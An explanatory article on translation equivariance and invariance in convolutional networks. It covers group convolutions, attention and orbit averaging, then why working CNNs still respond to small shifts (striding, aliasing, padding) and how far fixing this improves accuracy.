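# Built-in invariances of convolutional networks and how far their match to the data explains generalisation

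## What is a built-in symmetry, and how do convolution and other designs provide it?

A convolutional neural network is a machine-learning model used mostly for images, but also for sound, video and other data laid out on a grid. It slides small templates, called filters, across its input and records how well each one matches at every position. Because the network uses the same filters at every position, a cat in the left half of a photograph produces the same responses as a cat in the right half, only further to the left. This symmetry is *built in* because it holds before training starts, whatever numbers the filters contain. Leen listed ways to make a learner's output ignore changes such as this shift in position, and called this one "hard-wired".

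Convolutional networks do well on images outside their training set, and a popular explanation is that their built-in symmetry matches the world, since a cat is still a cat when it moves. Testing this explanation requires defining some terms.

A network contains adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Training adjusts them until the network's answers are nearly right on the *training data*, which are examples with known correct answers. The goal is a low *test error*, the expected error on new inputs, which come from the same distribution as the training data unless stated otherwise. A network with low test error generalises. The *sample complexity* of a task is the number of training examples a learner needs to reach a given test error.

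Training data alone never determine what a network should do on new inputs, because huge numbers of weight settings fit the same thousand photographs but give different outputs for the next one. A learner's *inductive bias* is whatever makes it favour some of these solutions over others that fit equally well. Jespersen (2026), in *Graph Neural Networks for Astrophysics and Cosmology*, gives the convolutional network's use of the same weights at every pixel as a standard example.

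### Groups, orbits, invariance, equivariance

A *symmetry* of a task is a transformation of the input that leaves the correct answer unchanged or changes it in a known way. For example, shifting a photograph of a cat doesn't change its label, "cat". If the task is to trace the cat's outline, the outline shifts with the cat.

A *group* is a set of transformations that one can combine and undo without leaving the set. Lippmann and Hamprecht (2026), in *Rotational Equivariance in Machine Learning*, list the formal requirements: combining two members gives a member, the way a chain of combinations is grouped doesn't affect the result, doing nothing counts as a member, and every member has an inverse. Shifts of a pixel grid form a group, since two shifts in a row make a shift and any shift can be undone by shifting back.

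The *orbit* of an input $x$ is the set $\{gx : g \in G\}$, where $gx$ is the result of applying transformation $g$ to $x$. On a ring of six pixels, values shifted off the right end return on the left. Under these shifts, the orbit of $(0,1,3,0,0,0)$ has six members, that of $(1,0,1,0,1,0)$ has two, and that of a constant signal has one. The ring is a simplification, because real images have edges and a shift leaves a gap that has to be filled.

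A function $f$ has *invariance* when transforming the input does nothing to the output:

$$f(gx) = f(x) \quad \text{for every } g \text{ in } G.$$

It has *equivariance* when the output transforms in step:

$$f(gx) = g\,f(x) \quad \text{for every } g \text{ in } G.$$

In Jespersen's example, when a molecule is rotated, its total energy stays the same, which is invariance, while the force on each atom rotates with it, which is equivariance. The $g$ on the right-hand side may act differently from the $g$ on the left, because outputs and inputs can be different kinds of object. For this reason, Cohen and Welling (2016), in *Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks*, write the general condition with two separate symbols. They also point out that invariance is the special case in which the action on the output leaves it unchanged.

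Invariance reduces the number of answers a classifier has to fix. Suppose the six pixels on the ring are each black or white, which gives 64 possible images. An arbitrary yes-or-no classifier has a separate answer to fix for each image. The images fall into only 14 orbits under shifts, and an invariant classifier must give the same answer throughout an orbit, so it has only 14 answers to fix. It can still classify every image correctly if the true answers respect the symmetry, but otherwise it will get some of them wrong however much training data it has.

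Equivariance constrains the learner more subtly. Cohen and Welling point out that if an equivariant network $f$ maps two different inputs $x$ and $y$ (two photographs of faces, say) to the same output, it must also map the transformed inputs $gx$ and $gy$ to the same output, because $f(gx) = g f(x) = g f(y) = f(gy)$. When $g$ is a translation, a network that learns to treat two things alike in one position must treat them alike in every position, and the popular explanation of why convolutional networks generalise starts from this property.

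### Why a convolutional layer commutes with shifts

A network is a stack of layers, each of which turns one array of numbers into another. For an image $x$ with several channels (red, green and blue, in the first layer), a convolutional layer computes

$$y_c(p) = \sigma\Big(b_c + \sum_{c'} \sum_{q \in W} w_{c,c'}(q)\; x_{c'}(p+q)\Big).$$

Here $p$ is a position, $W$ is a small window of offsets such as the nine offsets of a 3×3 square, $c'$ runs over the input channels, $b_c$ is a constant called the bias, and $\sigma$ is a non-linear function, usually the rectifier, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The array $y_c$ is a *feature map*. The formula is strictly a correlation, since a true convolution has a minus sign where this has a plus, but Cohen and Welling, like nearly everyone else, call both convolutions.

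Neither $w$ nor $b$ has the index $p$, so the layer uses the same filter weights at every position. This is called *weight sharing*.

Now shift the input. Let $T_t$ be the shift by $t$, so that $(T_t x)(p) = x(p-t)$, and leave out the channels to keep the lines short. The output for the shifted input, at position $p$, is

$$\sigma\Big(b + \sum_q w(q)\,(T_t x)(p+q)\Big) = \sigma\Big(b + \sum_q w(q)\, x(p+q-t)\Big) = \sigma\Big(b + \sum_q w(q)\, x\big((p-t)+q\big)\Big) = y(p-t).$$

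The first equality applies the definition of the shift, the second regroups the terms, and the third uses the layer's formula, evaluated at $p-t$. Since $y(p-t)$ is the old feature map shifted by $t$, shifting the input and then applying the layer gives the same result as applying the layer and then shifting its output.

The third equality depends on weight sharing. If the filter varied with position, the sum would use the weights for $p$, whereas the old output at $p-t$ used the weights for $p-t$, so the equality would not follow. The bias and the non-linear function must also be the same at every position.

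A stack of shift-equivariant layers is also shift-equivariant, because each layer passes the shift on to the next. Cohen and Welling qualify this with "at least up to edge-effects". *Generalization capabilities of translationally equivariant neural networks (2021)* shows that a layer that skips positions to save computation, moving its filter in steps of $s$ pixels, is equivariant only to shifts by multiples of $s$.

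In a numerical example on the ring of six pixels, the filter computes the next pixel minus the current pixel, with no bias, and is followed by the rectifier. Together, they detect where the signal rises.

| | Input | After the filter | After the rectifier | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (0, 1, 3, 0, 0, 0) | (1, 2, −3, 0, 0, 0) | (1, 2, 0, 0, 0, 0) | 0.5 |
| Shifted by one | (0, 0, 1, 3, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 2, −3, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 2, 0, 0, 0) | 0.5 |
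| Shifted by four | (3, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1) | (−3, 0, 0, 0, 1, 2) | (0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 2) | 0.5 |

The output moves exactly as far as the input, even in the last row, where the pattern straddles the join of the ring.

#### The converse

So weight sharing gives equivariance. Conversely, any linear layer that commutes with shifts must be a convolution.

To see why, write the layer as a matrix $A$ acting on a ring of $N$ pixels, and feed it a single bright pixel at position 0. The output is the first column of $A$. Now put the bright pixel at position $m$ instead. Equivariance demands the same output moved along by $m$ places, so column $m$ of the matrix is the first column moved along by $m$. Every input is a weighted sum of single bright pixels, and the layer is linear, so that first column has settled everything. The entry of $A$ in row $k$ and column $m$ can depend only on the difference $k-m$,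 which gives

$$(Ax)_k = \sum_m a_{k-m}\, x_m,$$

a convolution. Mathematicians call such a matrix circulant. *Pixel-Translation-Equivariant Quantum Convolutional Neural Networks via Fourier Multiplexers (2026)* puts the result as an equivalence (a matrix is circulant if and only if it commutes with all shifts) and draws the consequence for the number of free weights, which falls from $N^2$ to $N$. Weiler, in *Convolutional networks & translation equivariance*, carries the argument over to continuous images, and also shows that an equivariant layer can add only a constant bias.

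One could therefore start from the symmetry and derive the architecture, as Jespersen's review does. The derivation gives convolution only if the map is assumed to be linear. Multiplying every pixel by the average of the whole image also commutes with shifts, but it isn't a convolution because it is nonlinear.

### Weight sharing and locality are separate restrictions

Neither argument requires the window $W$ to be small. A filter as wide as the image, with a separate weight for every offset, is as equivariant as a 3×3 one. *Locality*, the restriction that each unit takes input only from a small neighbourhood, is an additional design choice. Weiler says that it "does not follow from equivariance", and *On Universality Classes of Equivariant Networks (2025)* first describes all the shift-equivariant linear maps, then introduces narrow filters as an extra restriction that matches practice.

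A layer can also have locality without sharing. In a *locally connected* layer, each unit connects to a small window with its own weights. A *dense* layer has neither restriction, so every output unit connects to every input pixel with its own weight. The counts below show how many free weights each restriction removes, for one input channel and one output map of the same size, without biases.

| Layer | Local? | Shared? | Ring of 6, window of 2 | 32×32 image, window of 3×3 |
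|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | no | no | 36 | 1,048,576 |
| Locally connected | yes | no | 12 | 9,216 |
| Convolution, full-width filter | no | yes | 6 | 1,024 |
| Convolution, small filter | yes | yes | 2 | 9 |

The ordinary convolutional layer has about 116,500 times fewer weights than the dense layer. Locality reduces the number by a factor of roughly 114, and sharing reduces it by a further factor of 1,024. On a 64×64 image, the dense layer would need almost 17 million weights, while the small convolution would still need nine. Thickstun notes in *Convolutional Neural Networks* that, in general, the number of weights in a convolution does not grow with the image.

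A comparison between a convolutional network and a dense one cannot by itself show how much the symmetry helps, because the two networks also differ in locality. Locality is the assumption that nearby pixels are more closely related than distant ones. This assumption is reasonable for photographs, but it doesn't determine how the network responds when the image shifts.

Depth weakens the locality bias, as Thickstun notes, because units in later layers depend on larger patches of the input. In a stack of 3×3 layers, a unit in the second layer depends on a 5×5 patch and one in the third layer on a 7×7 patch. The equivariance remains exact at any depth.

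Small filters and weight sharing together provide a property that neither provides alone. Weiler observes that the group-theoretic account covers only shifts of the whole image, whereas a network with small shared filters also responds consistently when one part of the image moves, such as a dog crossing a lawn, or a corner or edge that appears in a new place. The dog's feature responses move with it, at least while the filter windows do not straddle its outline. This may well be more useful in practice than symmetry under whole-image shifts, because photographs rarely differ by a shift of everything in them.

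### From a moving feature map to a fixed answer

Equivariance is not what a classifier ultimately needs. "Cat" should not move when the cat does. The usual remedy is *global average pooling*, which replaces each feature map by its average over all positions:

$$m_c = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P} y_c(p),$$

where $P$ is the set of positions. A shift only rearranges the terms of this sum, so the average cannot change. In the example above it is 0.5 in every row. Taking the maximum over positions would work equally well. Any further layers that receive only these averages inherit the invariance.

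The older alternative is to *flatten* the feature maps, which means writing all their values in one long list, and feed the list to a dense layer. The dense layer breaks the symmetry, even though every earlier layer preserves it. For example, a dense unit with weights 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 returns $1\cdot1 + 2\cdot2 = 5$ on the output $(1,2,0,0,0,0)$, but $2\cdot1 + 3\cdot2 = 8$ on the shifted output $(0,1,2,0,0,0)$.

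A linear unit on the flattened map is invariant to all shifts exactly when its six weights are equal, in which case it computes a multiple of the average. Training could in principle make the weights equal, but the design doesn't guarantee it. A network with convolutional layers and a dense top therefore has built-in equivariance in its feature maps but no built-in invariance in its output. People who say that "convolutional networks are translation invariant" are often talking about this kind of network.

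Pooling by averaging discards the pattern's position, as intended, but it also discards the positions of the responses relative to each other, which the designer may want to keep. For example, the maps $(1,2,0,0,0,0)$ and $(1,0,0,2,0,0)$ both average to 0.5, though no shift turns one into the other. Designers therefore keep the maps equivariant for as long as possible and pool at the end. Cohen and Welling argue that a layer given invariant features cannot distinguish an eye above a mouth from an eye beside it.

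### Building in other symmetries

Jespersen, following earlier work on geometric deep learning, presents all of this as one recipe. The designer chooses a group, stacks layers equivariant to it with pointwise non-linear functions in between, may coarsen the grid along the way, and finishes with an invariant readout. Choosing the group of shifts gives convolution, and other groups give other architectures.

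#### Rotations and flips

An ordinary convolutional layer is not equivariant to rotation. Cohen and Welling show that filtering a rotated image gives the same result as filtering the original image with the filter rotated the opposite way, then rotating the output. Unless the filter looks the same after rotation, this result is not simply a rotated version of the original feature map. This suggests giving the layer every rotated copy of each filter. Rotating the image would then rotate the feature maps and change which copy produces each one, so the full set of maps would be equivariant.

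*Group convolution* guarantees this. Where an ordinary filter $\psi$ slides over the image, a group-convolution filter slides and turns:

$$[f \star \psi](g) = \sum_{y} f(y)\,\psi(g^{-1}y),$$

with $f$ the image, $y$ running over pixels, and $g$ running over a whole group. When $g$ is only ever a shift, this is ordinary convolution. Cohen and Welling used the group that mathematicians call p4, all combinations of shifts and quarter turns, and the larger p4m, which adds mirror reflections. With p4 the output has one number for each position *and* each of four orientations, so one filter produces four planes. Turn the image by 90 degrees and each plane turns, while the four planes also move round by one place. The next layer's filters must then range over positions and orientations as well:

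$$[f \star \psi](g) = \sum_{h \in G} f(h)\,\psi(g^{-1}h).$$

The proof of equivariance is the same as before, except that a substitution by a group element $u$ replaces the regrouping by $t$. Pooling over positions and orientations at the end makes the output invariant to both.

The four planes share one set of weights, but filters in later layers are four times as deep, so Cohen and Welling halved the number of filters per layer to keep the parameter count roughly constant. On a set of 62,000 randomly rotated handwritten digits, their plain seven-layer network misclassified 5.03% of test images and the p4 version 2.28%. A third network pooled over the four orientations after every layer, which made its features rotation-invariant from the start. Its error was 3.21%, better than the plain network but clearly worse than the p4 network, which is decent evidence for keeping features equivariant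 until the end of the network.

Cohen and Welling also tried CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Replacing the ordinary convolutions in a 44-layer network with p4m convolutions reduced its error from 9.45% to 6.46%, with about the same number of parameters and no extra training images. The network improved even though the data do not have the symmetry it gained, since cars and horses in photographs are usually the right way up, as Cohen and Welling remark. The benefit may come from edges and textures, which do appear in every orientation, but the experiment does not settle whether this is the reason.

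On a square grid, the method handles only quarter-turn rotations exactly, and a layer that lists every member of its group requires a lot of computation when the group is large. For continuous rotations in three dimensions, Lippmann and Hamprecht describe other constructions, including *canonicalisation*, which first turns each input to a standard pose and then applies an ordinary network.

#### Sets, and attention

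Sometimes the order of the inputs means nothing at all. A catalogue of galaxies is the same catalogue after someone sorts it by brightness. The relevant group is then all permutations, and the simplest invariant design applies one function $\varphi$ to every element, adds up the results, and processes the sum with a second function $\rho$:

$$f(x_1,\dots,x_n) = \rho\Big(\sum_{i} \varphi(x_i)\Big).$$

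A sum does not depend on the order of its terms, so the invariance is immediate.

Jespersen reproduces a result about equivariant linear layers from the Deep Sets work of Zaheer and colleagues (2017). A matrix that commutes with every permutation can have only two distinct entries, one on the diagonal and another everywhere else. Output $i$ is therefore a multiple of input $i$ plus a multiple of the sum of all the other inputs. On six elements, a dense layer has 36 weights, equivariance to shifts cuts them to 6, and equivariance to all permutations cuts them to 2. A larger symmetry group leaves fewer free weights but also limits what the layer can express. For example, an image classifier invariant to all pixel permutations would have to give a photograph the same label after its pixels were shuffled.

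The transformer, the architecture behind current language models, is a permutation-equivariant design with something added to spoil the symmetry. Its core operation is *attention*. From each element's feature vector $f_i$ the layer computes, with three weight matrices common to all elements, a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. The new vector for element $i$ is then a weighted average of all the values,

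$$f_i' = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, v_j, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i^{\mathsf T} k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_\ell \exp(q_i^{\mathsf T} k_\ell/\sqrt{d})},$$

with $d$ the length of the key vectors. Lippmann and Hamprecht describe this as passing messages on a network in which every element neighbours every other. The formula nowhere uses the *number* $i$, only the content $f_i$, so reordering the inputs reorders the outputs and changes nothing else.

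Attention's equivariance to permutations is a defect for sentences, since "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" contain the same words, and for images cut into patches. Practitioners therefore add position codes, numbers that mark where each element stands. Without these codes, attention over a ring of pixels is equivariant to shifts, because a shift is one kind of permutation. Giving each place a separate code removes equivariance to shifts and to other permutations. Codes that depend only on the offset between two elements preserve equivariance to shifts but not to other permutations.

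#### Orbit averaging

All the designs so far restrict the inside of the network. *Orbit averaging* leaves the inside alone. Take any function $f$ whatever, and define

$$F(x) = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g \in G} f(gx).$$

$F$ runs $f$ on every transformed copy of the input and averages the outputs. If the input is first transformed by $h$, the average is over $f(ghx)$ instead of $f(gx)$. As $g$ goes through the whole group, so does $gh$, in a different order. The average is therefore the same, which makes $F$ invariant. This kind of averaging predates group convolution, and Cohen and Welling cite several earlier uses.

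Averaging over shifts is closely related to convolution. Suppose a single unit computes the rectified difference of the second and first pixels and has no connection to the other four. On $(0,1,3,0,0,0)$ it gives 1. Over the six shifts of the ring, it gives 1, 2, 0, 0, 0 and 0, with mean 0.5. A convolutional layer that applies this unit at every position, followed by global average pooling, also gives 0.5. The same holds for deep convolutional networks. By equivariance, the value of the top feature map at position $p$ equals its value at position 0 for a suitably shifted input, so averaging over positions is the same as averaging over shifts. Naive averaging over the shifts of a 32×32 image needs 1,024 runs, while the convolutional network gets the same average from one run because neighbouring positions share intermediate results.

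Orbit averaging is useful in theoretical work because it turns any model into an invariant one, so theorists can compare the two directly. All of these methods guarantee the symmetry exactly, whereas data augmentation only encourages it by training an unconstrained network on transformed copies of its examples.

### What the first designers wanted from weight sharing

Fukushima (1980), in *Neocognitron*, set out to build a network that recognises a pattern regardless of its position. The network's predecessor, the cognitron, treated the same pattern at two positions as two different patterns. Most commercial character readers of the time needed the position of each character normalised beforehand, which is hard to do when the character is noisy or distorted. Fukushima arranged cells in planes and gave all the cells in a plane the same input connections, shifted from cell to cell. Between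 these planes were layers of a second kind of cell, which responded if at least one cell in a small area below did. At the top, each plane had shrunk to one cell that covered the entire input.

The neocognitron learned without labels and needed a special procedure to share weights between cells. For each stimulus, the procedure picked strongly responding cells as representatives, at most one per plane, strengthened their connections, and copied the same changes to every other cell in each representative's plane. Fukushima conceded that nobody knew whether real nervous systems do anything similar.

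Nine years later, the emphasis had moved to generalisation. In *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network*, Le Cun, Boser and colleagues trained a network to read handwritten digits from US postal codes. They wrote that a fully connected network powerful enough for the task would have "far too many parameters to be able to generalize correctly", so they aimed to use as few free parameters as possible without making the network too weak. They justified sharing weights across the image by arguing that a feature detector useful in one part is probably useful in others, partly because distortion can move a digit's strokes from their usual places. They called the reduction in parameters an "interesting side-effect" of sharing, and then mentioned "a certain level of shift invariance".

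The founding papers contain two reasons to expect weight sharing to work. It builds in a symmetry, and it greatly reduces the number of free parameters. The first layer of the 1989 network had 2,304 units with 26 connections each, nearly 60,000 connections in all, but only 104 free parameters. The whole network had 98,442 connections and 2,578 free parameters, and it misclassified 3.4% of its test digits.

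The symmetry was less thorough. Preprocessing had already scaled every digit to fit a 16×16 frame, which left few large shifts for the network to handle. The output layer was also dense, and it was the only layer with no weight sharing. Each of its ten units connected to all 192 values of the last feature maps, so the layer held 1,930 of the network's 2,578 free parameters, including biases, or about three quarters of the total.

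## Are working convolutional networks really unaffected by shifts?

Working convolutional networks are usually affected by shifts. The proof that a convolutional layer commutes with shifts assumes that the filter is applied at every position and that the image has no edges. For the final output to stay the same, the network must also average over positions at the end. Most working networks skip positions, nearly all process images with edges, and several well-known ones end in dense layers. In some of them, shifting a photograph by one pixel, which a viewer wouldn't notice, often changes the predicted class.

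### Striding and aliasing

Networks shrink their feature maps from layer to layer, which saves computation and lets later units cover more of the image. The usual method is *striding*, in which a layer keeps, say, every second value. On the six-pixel ring, the rectified feature map was (1,2,0,0,0,0), with an average of 0.5. Keeping positions 0, 2 and 4 leaves (1,0,0), with an average of 1/3. If the input moves by one pixel, the map becomes (0,1,2,0,0,0), and the same positions hold (0,2,0), with an average of 2/3. Global average pooling therefore gives different outputs for the two inputs, because the shift changes which values the layer keeps as well as their order.

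A shift by two pixels gives (0,1,0) and 1/3 again, so shifts by multiples of the stride still leave the final output unchanged. But the strides of successive layers multiply. Five layers with a stride of 2 have a combined stride of 32, so in two dimensions only one shift in 1,024 is a multiple of the stride in both directions. In *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, Azulay and Weiss (2018) put the combined stride of InceptionResNetV2, a large image classifier, at 60, which reduces this to one shift in 3,600.

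Skipping positions does no harm when neighbouring values are similar, but it distorts detail that is too fine for the coarser grid. According to the sampling theorem, a grid can represent a wave only if it has at least two samples per cycle. When a layer discards samples, a wave too fine for the remaining grid appears as a coarser wave that was never in the signal, an effect called *aliasing*. For example, the pattern (1,0,1,0,1,0) alternates as fast as the pixels allow. Keeping every second value gives (1,1,1), or (0,0,0) after a one-pixel shift, so fine stripes become a uniform field whose brightness depends on where the stripes were. Zhang (2019), in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, compares aliasing to the wheels that seem to spin backwards in films.

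If a map has no such fine detail, one can interpolate the discarded values from the kept ones. Azulay and Weiss prove that average pooling then gives the same output after a shift, despite the stride. Every kept value contributes equally to the interpolated map, so the sum over the kept positions is a fixed multiple of the sum over all positions, which a shift doesn't change.

Cameras can move by fractions of a pixel, and even a network without strides isn't exactly equivariant to those shifts. The rectifier puts sharp corners into a smooth signal, which adds frequencies too high for the pixel grid to represent. Scanvic, Barthélemy and Tachella (2025), in *Translation-Equivariance of Normalization Layers and Aliasing in Convolutional Neural Networks*, draw the same distinction between whole-pixel and fractional shifts for normalisation layers, which rescale feature maps to keep training stable.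 Batch normalisation, the most common kind, is equivariant to both. The kind in ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, is equivariant only to whole-pixel shifts, because it divides the values at each position by their own standard deviation. A layer that learns a separate scale for every position is equivariant to neither, because it treats the same feature differently at different positions, as a filter without weight sharing does.

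### Edges and dense layers

At the edge of an image, a filter extends past the last pixel, and most networks fill the missing positions with zeros. This *zero padding* makes the output depend on the distance to the edge, even when the image is uniform. Suppose each unit adds up its own pixel and the two neighbours, and the input is six pixels that all equal 1. If the pixels formed a ring, every output would be 3. With zeros beyond the ends, the output is (2,3,3,3,3,2), and a second such layer gives (5,8,9,9,8,5). The effect of the edge reaches one pixel further inwards with each layer.

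Networks do use this cue. *Convolutional Neural Networks Are Not Invariant to Translation* (Biscione and Bowers, 2021) describes an experiment in which Kayhan and van Gemert (2020) widened the padding from one pixel to two so that every filter weight passes over every pixel of the map. The change stopped networks from learning shortcuts based on an object's absolute location and made them less sensitive to shifts on 32×32 images. It helped only slightly on the 224×224 images that Biscione and Bowers used.

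Dense final layers hurt accuracy more under large shifts, because they have separate weights for every position. Alabau-Bosque, Vila-Tomás and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs*. They used VGG-16, an older network with a large dense top, and 160 classes from ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs. Over shifts of up to 50 pixels in each direction, the original network lost an average of 9 points of accuracy relative to centred images. Replacing the dense block with global average pooling and one small dense layer cut the loss to 6 points and the trainable weights from 5.2 million to 82,000. Adding the losses back gives an accuracy on centred images of roughly 73% for the original and 72% for the modified version.

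Some sensitivity to shifts remained, which Alabau-Bosque and colleagues traced to striding by testing a small network on handwritten digits. The network's accuracy rose and fell periodically as the digit moved, peaking when the shift was a multiple of the pooling width.

### How often a shift changes the answer

Azulay and Weiss tested widely used ImageNet classifiers on 1,000 photographs. They cropped each photograph as in training, moved the crop by one pixel diagonally, and compared the top predictions. Depending on the network, the prediction changed for about 5% to 14% of images. They also shrank photographs to 100 pixels on the shorter side and placed them in a black frame. A one-pixel move then changed the prediction for 11% to nearly 30% of images. When they trained classifiers on the early layers, predictions changed less than 5% of the time. The rate rose with depth, as one would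 expect if each stride makes the network more sensitive to shifts.

The networks had trained on random crops, which is data augmentation with shifts. Azulay and Weiss found that this had taught them to ignore one-pixel shifts, but mainly in images similar to the training images. The chance of a changed prediction was near zero for test images that closely resembled training images and approached 30% for the least typical ones, even with ordinary crops.

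Biscione and Bowers set a harder test by asking whether a network that has learned an object in one place recognises it everywhere. They put small items at the left edge of a black canvas, trained each network to at least 95% accuracy there, and then moved the same items around the canvas. Of five standard architectures that started from random weights, only DenseNet-121 did well on most of the datasets. AlexNet and the basic VGG16, which both end in dense layers, performed at chance. Giving VGG16 global average pooling raised its accuracy to about 98%, but ResNet-50 failed even though it has global average pooling. Biscione and Bowers could not explain this failure, though ResNet-50's accuracy formed a checkerboard pattern across the canvas, which suggests that striding played a part.

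However, all the networks could learn invariance to position. After training on ImageNet and then on handwritten letters shown in one place, VGG16 recognised 84% of the letters across the canvas, compared with 5% without the ImageNet training and about 4% by chance. Pretraining on simple images also worked, provided that every class appeared everywhere on the canvas. When each region had its own two letters, the network did not learn general invariance to position, even though it had trained on the whole canvas.

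A network can lose an invariance it learned in this way, which couldn't happen if the invariance were built in. In networks that had learned to recognise rendered 3D objects anywhere on the canvas, accuracy fell from at least 95% to about 80% after further training on the same objects in one place.

### Measuring learned equivariance

If training can supply the symmetry, a convolutional design may not be necessary for it. Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, compared hundreds of trained image classifiers, including vision transformers, which cut the image into patches and apply attention to them. Their measure shifts the input by a small distance $t$, runs the network $f$, shifts the output back, and takes the rate of change at $t=0$:

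$$\mathcal{L}f(x) = \frac{d}{dt}\Big|_{t=0} T_t^{-1} f(T_t x).$$

For an equivariant network, $T_t^{-1} f(T_t x)$ equals $f(x)$ for every $t$, so the derivative is zero. Class scores have no position, so they don't need to be shifted back. The *local equivariance error* is the average of $\|\mathcal{L}f(x)\|^2$ over many images, divided by the number of outputs. The chain rule splits $\mathcal{L}f$ into one contribution per layer.

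In convolutional networks, much of the error came from downsampling and from non-linear functions such as the rectifier. In transformers, the largest part came from first cutting the image into patches, which amounts to a convolution with a very long stride. The layer-by-layer breakdown of the error in ResNet-50 was almost the same for rotation and scaling as for shifts, so Gruver and colleagues identify aliasing as the common cause.

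Trained transformers were often more equivariant than trained convolutional networks, and across architectures the more accurate models tended to have smaller equivariance error. This correlation is weak evidence that equivariance improves accuracy, because the models also differ in size, training data and augmentation, any of which could improve both. The ranking also depends on the kind of shift, and the derivative covers only tiny ones. In *Alias-Free ViT*, Michaeli and Soudry (2025) found that a plain vision transformer did better than three transformer-convolution hybrids under fractional shifts, but worse than all three when the crop moved by whole pixels.

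### Repairs

The textbook remedy for aliasing is to blur before discarding samples, which removes the detail that the coarser grid can't hold. Zhang added this step to existing networks. Max-pooling, for instance, takes the largest value in each small window and usually moves the window in steps of two. Zhang instead took the maximum at every position, blurred the result, and then kept every second value. For the signal (0,0,1,1,0,0,1,1), ordinary max-pooling gives (0,1,0,1), but it gives (1,1,1,1) after a one-pixel shift. With the blur, the results are (0.5,1,0.5,1) and (0.75,0.75,0.75,0.75), which both average 0.75.

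Blurring only partly fixes the problem, because later layers are non-linear. Azulay and Weiss give an example in which blurring makes the sums equal and the next rectifier makes them differ again. The same thing happens on the six-pixel ring with a blur that weights each pixel by a half and its two neighbours by a quarter each.

| Kept values | From (1,2,0,0,0,0) | From (0,1,2,0,0,0) | Averages |
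|---|---|---|---|
| Stride only | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 2, 0) | 1/3 and 2/3 |
| Blur, then stride | (1, 0.5, 0) | (0.25, 1.25, 0) | 1/2 and 1/2 |
| Blur, stride, subtract 1, rectify | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0.25, 0) | 0 and 1/12 |
| Adaptive polyphase sampling | (2, 0, 0) | (0, 2, 0) | 2/3 and 2/3 |

When Azulay and Weiss put blurred ImageNet networks through the test with shrunken photographs, a one-pixel shift still changed about 15% of predictions.

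*Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks* (Chaman and Dokmanić, 2020) introduces *adaptive polyphase sampling*, the method in the table's last row. A layer with a stride of 2 can keep either the even or the odd positions. An ordinary layer always keeps the even ones, while the adaptive layer keeps whichever set has the larger total energy. When the input shifts by one pixel, the two sets swap places, and the adaptive layer still picks the one with more energy. The outputs (2,0,0) and (0,2,0) are shifted copies of each other, so later layers stay equivariant. On a ring, this gives exact invariance to whole-pixel shifts without blur, but not to shifts by a fraction of a pixel.

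*Alias-free* layers very nearly cover both. For each non-linear function, the layer interpolates the map onto a finer grid, applies the function, removes the waves that the original grid can't represent, and returns to that grid. Michaeli and Soudry built a network of this kind from XCiT, a hybrid of transformer and convolutional layers. XCiT's attention compares channels instead of positions, and each comparison is a sum over all positions, which a shift leaves unchanged. Michaeli and Soudry also replaced zero padding with wrap-around padding and removed the position codes. Neither change reduced accuracy when they tried it alone on a small XCiT, so that network, at least, didn't need either cue to absolute position.

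All these guarantees concern *cyclic* shifts, which wrap around as on the ring. When a camera turns slightly, one column of pixels leaves the picture and a new one enters. The new image isn't a rearrangement of the old one, so the proofs don't apply. Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, tested such realistic shifts on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, counting an image as a failure if any one-pixel shift changed its predicted class. An ordinary ResNet-50 failed on 13.6% of images, the large transformer DINOv2 on 6.6%, and an alias-free convolutional network on 2.7%, so alias-free layers help considerably even with shifts their guarantees don't cover.

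Shifman and Weiss also propose a repair that needs no retraining. It scores every possible crop of the image with a fixed rule and passes only the highest-scoring crop to the network. After a small shift, the same crop usually still scores highest. For DINOv2, this reduced the failures to 1.2%, while accuracy fell from 84.1% to 82.4%.

### Does better invariance make a network more accurate?

Michaeli and Soudry trained three versions of XCiT-Small on ImageNet. In the table below, consistency is the percentage of test images whose predicted class stays the same after a random cyclic shift. In the last column, an image counts as correct only if the network classifies it correctly under every whole-pixel shift of up to six pixels in each direction (169 positions).

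| XCiT-Small | Accuracy | Consistency, whole-pixel | Consistency, half-pixel | Accuracy under the worst whole-pixel shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 82.0% | 91.4% | 89.8% | 70.9% |
| Polyphase | 81.3% | 100.0% | 94.0% | 81.3% |
| Alias-free | 81.8% | 99.5% | 99.4% | 81.3% |

Near-exact invariance raised worst-case accuracy by more than ten points but left ordinary accuracy almost unchanged. The ordinary test shows each photograph in one position. An inconsistent network gets some photographs right only because of their position and others wrong for the same reason, and over a large test set these effects can cancel out. The worst-case test counts only the harmful effects. Training for near-exact invariance took 487 hours instead of 69 on the same machine.

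The result fits poorly with the popular explanation of generalisation, because making the network's symmetry match the data's much more closely did not reduce test error. But the baseline already gave the same answer for nine in ten shifted images, so the experiment measures only the effect of going from approximate to exact invariance. A network with no shift symmetry at all might do far worse. Azulay and Weiss had earlier found something similar when they trained two small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, one with strides and one without. The network without strides was exactly invariant, but both had an accuracy of about 80%.

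Zhang, however, reported that blurring improved accuracy in all nine ImageNet architectures tested, by 0.03 to 1.95 percentage points. Better invariance probably doesn't explain most of this improvement, because the gains in accuracy don't follow the gains in consistency. AlexNet gained the most consistency, 4.33 points with the strongest blur, but only 0.03 points of accuracy. A weaker blur improved its consistency less and its accuracy more. Blurring also made ResNet-50 more robust to image noise, so it evidently does more than stabilise the network's output when the image shifts. Zhang describes it as a form of regularisation, which keeps a network from fitting chance patterns in its training data.

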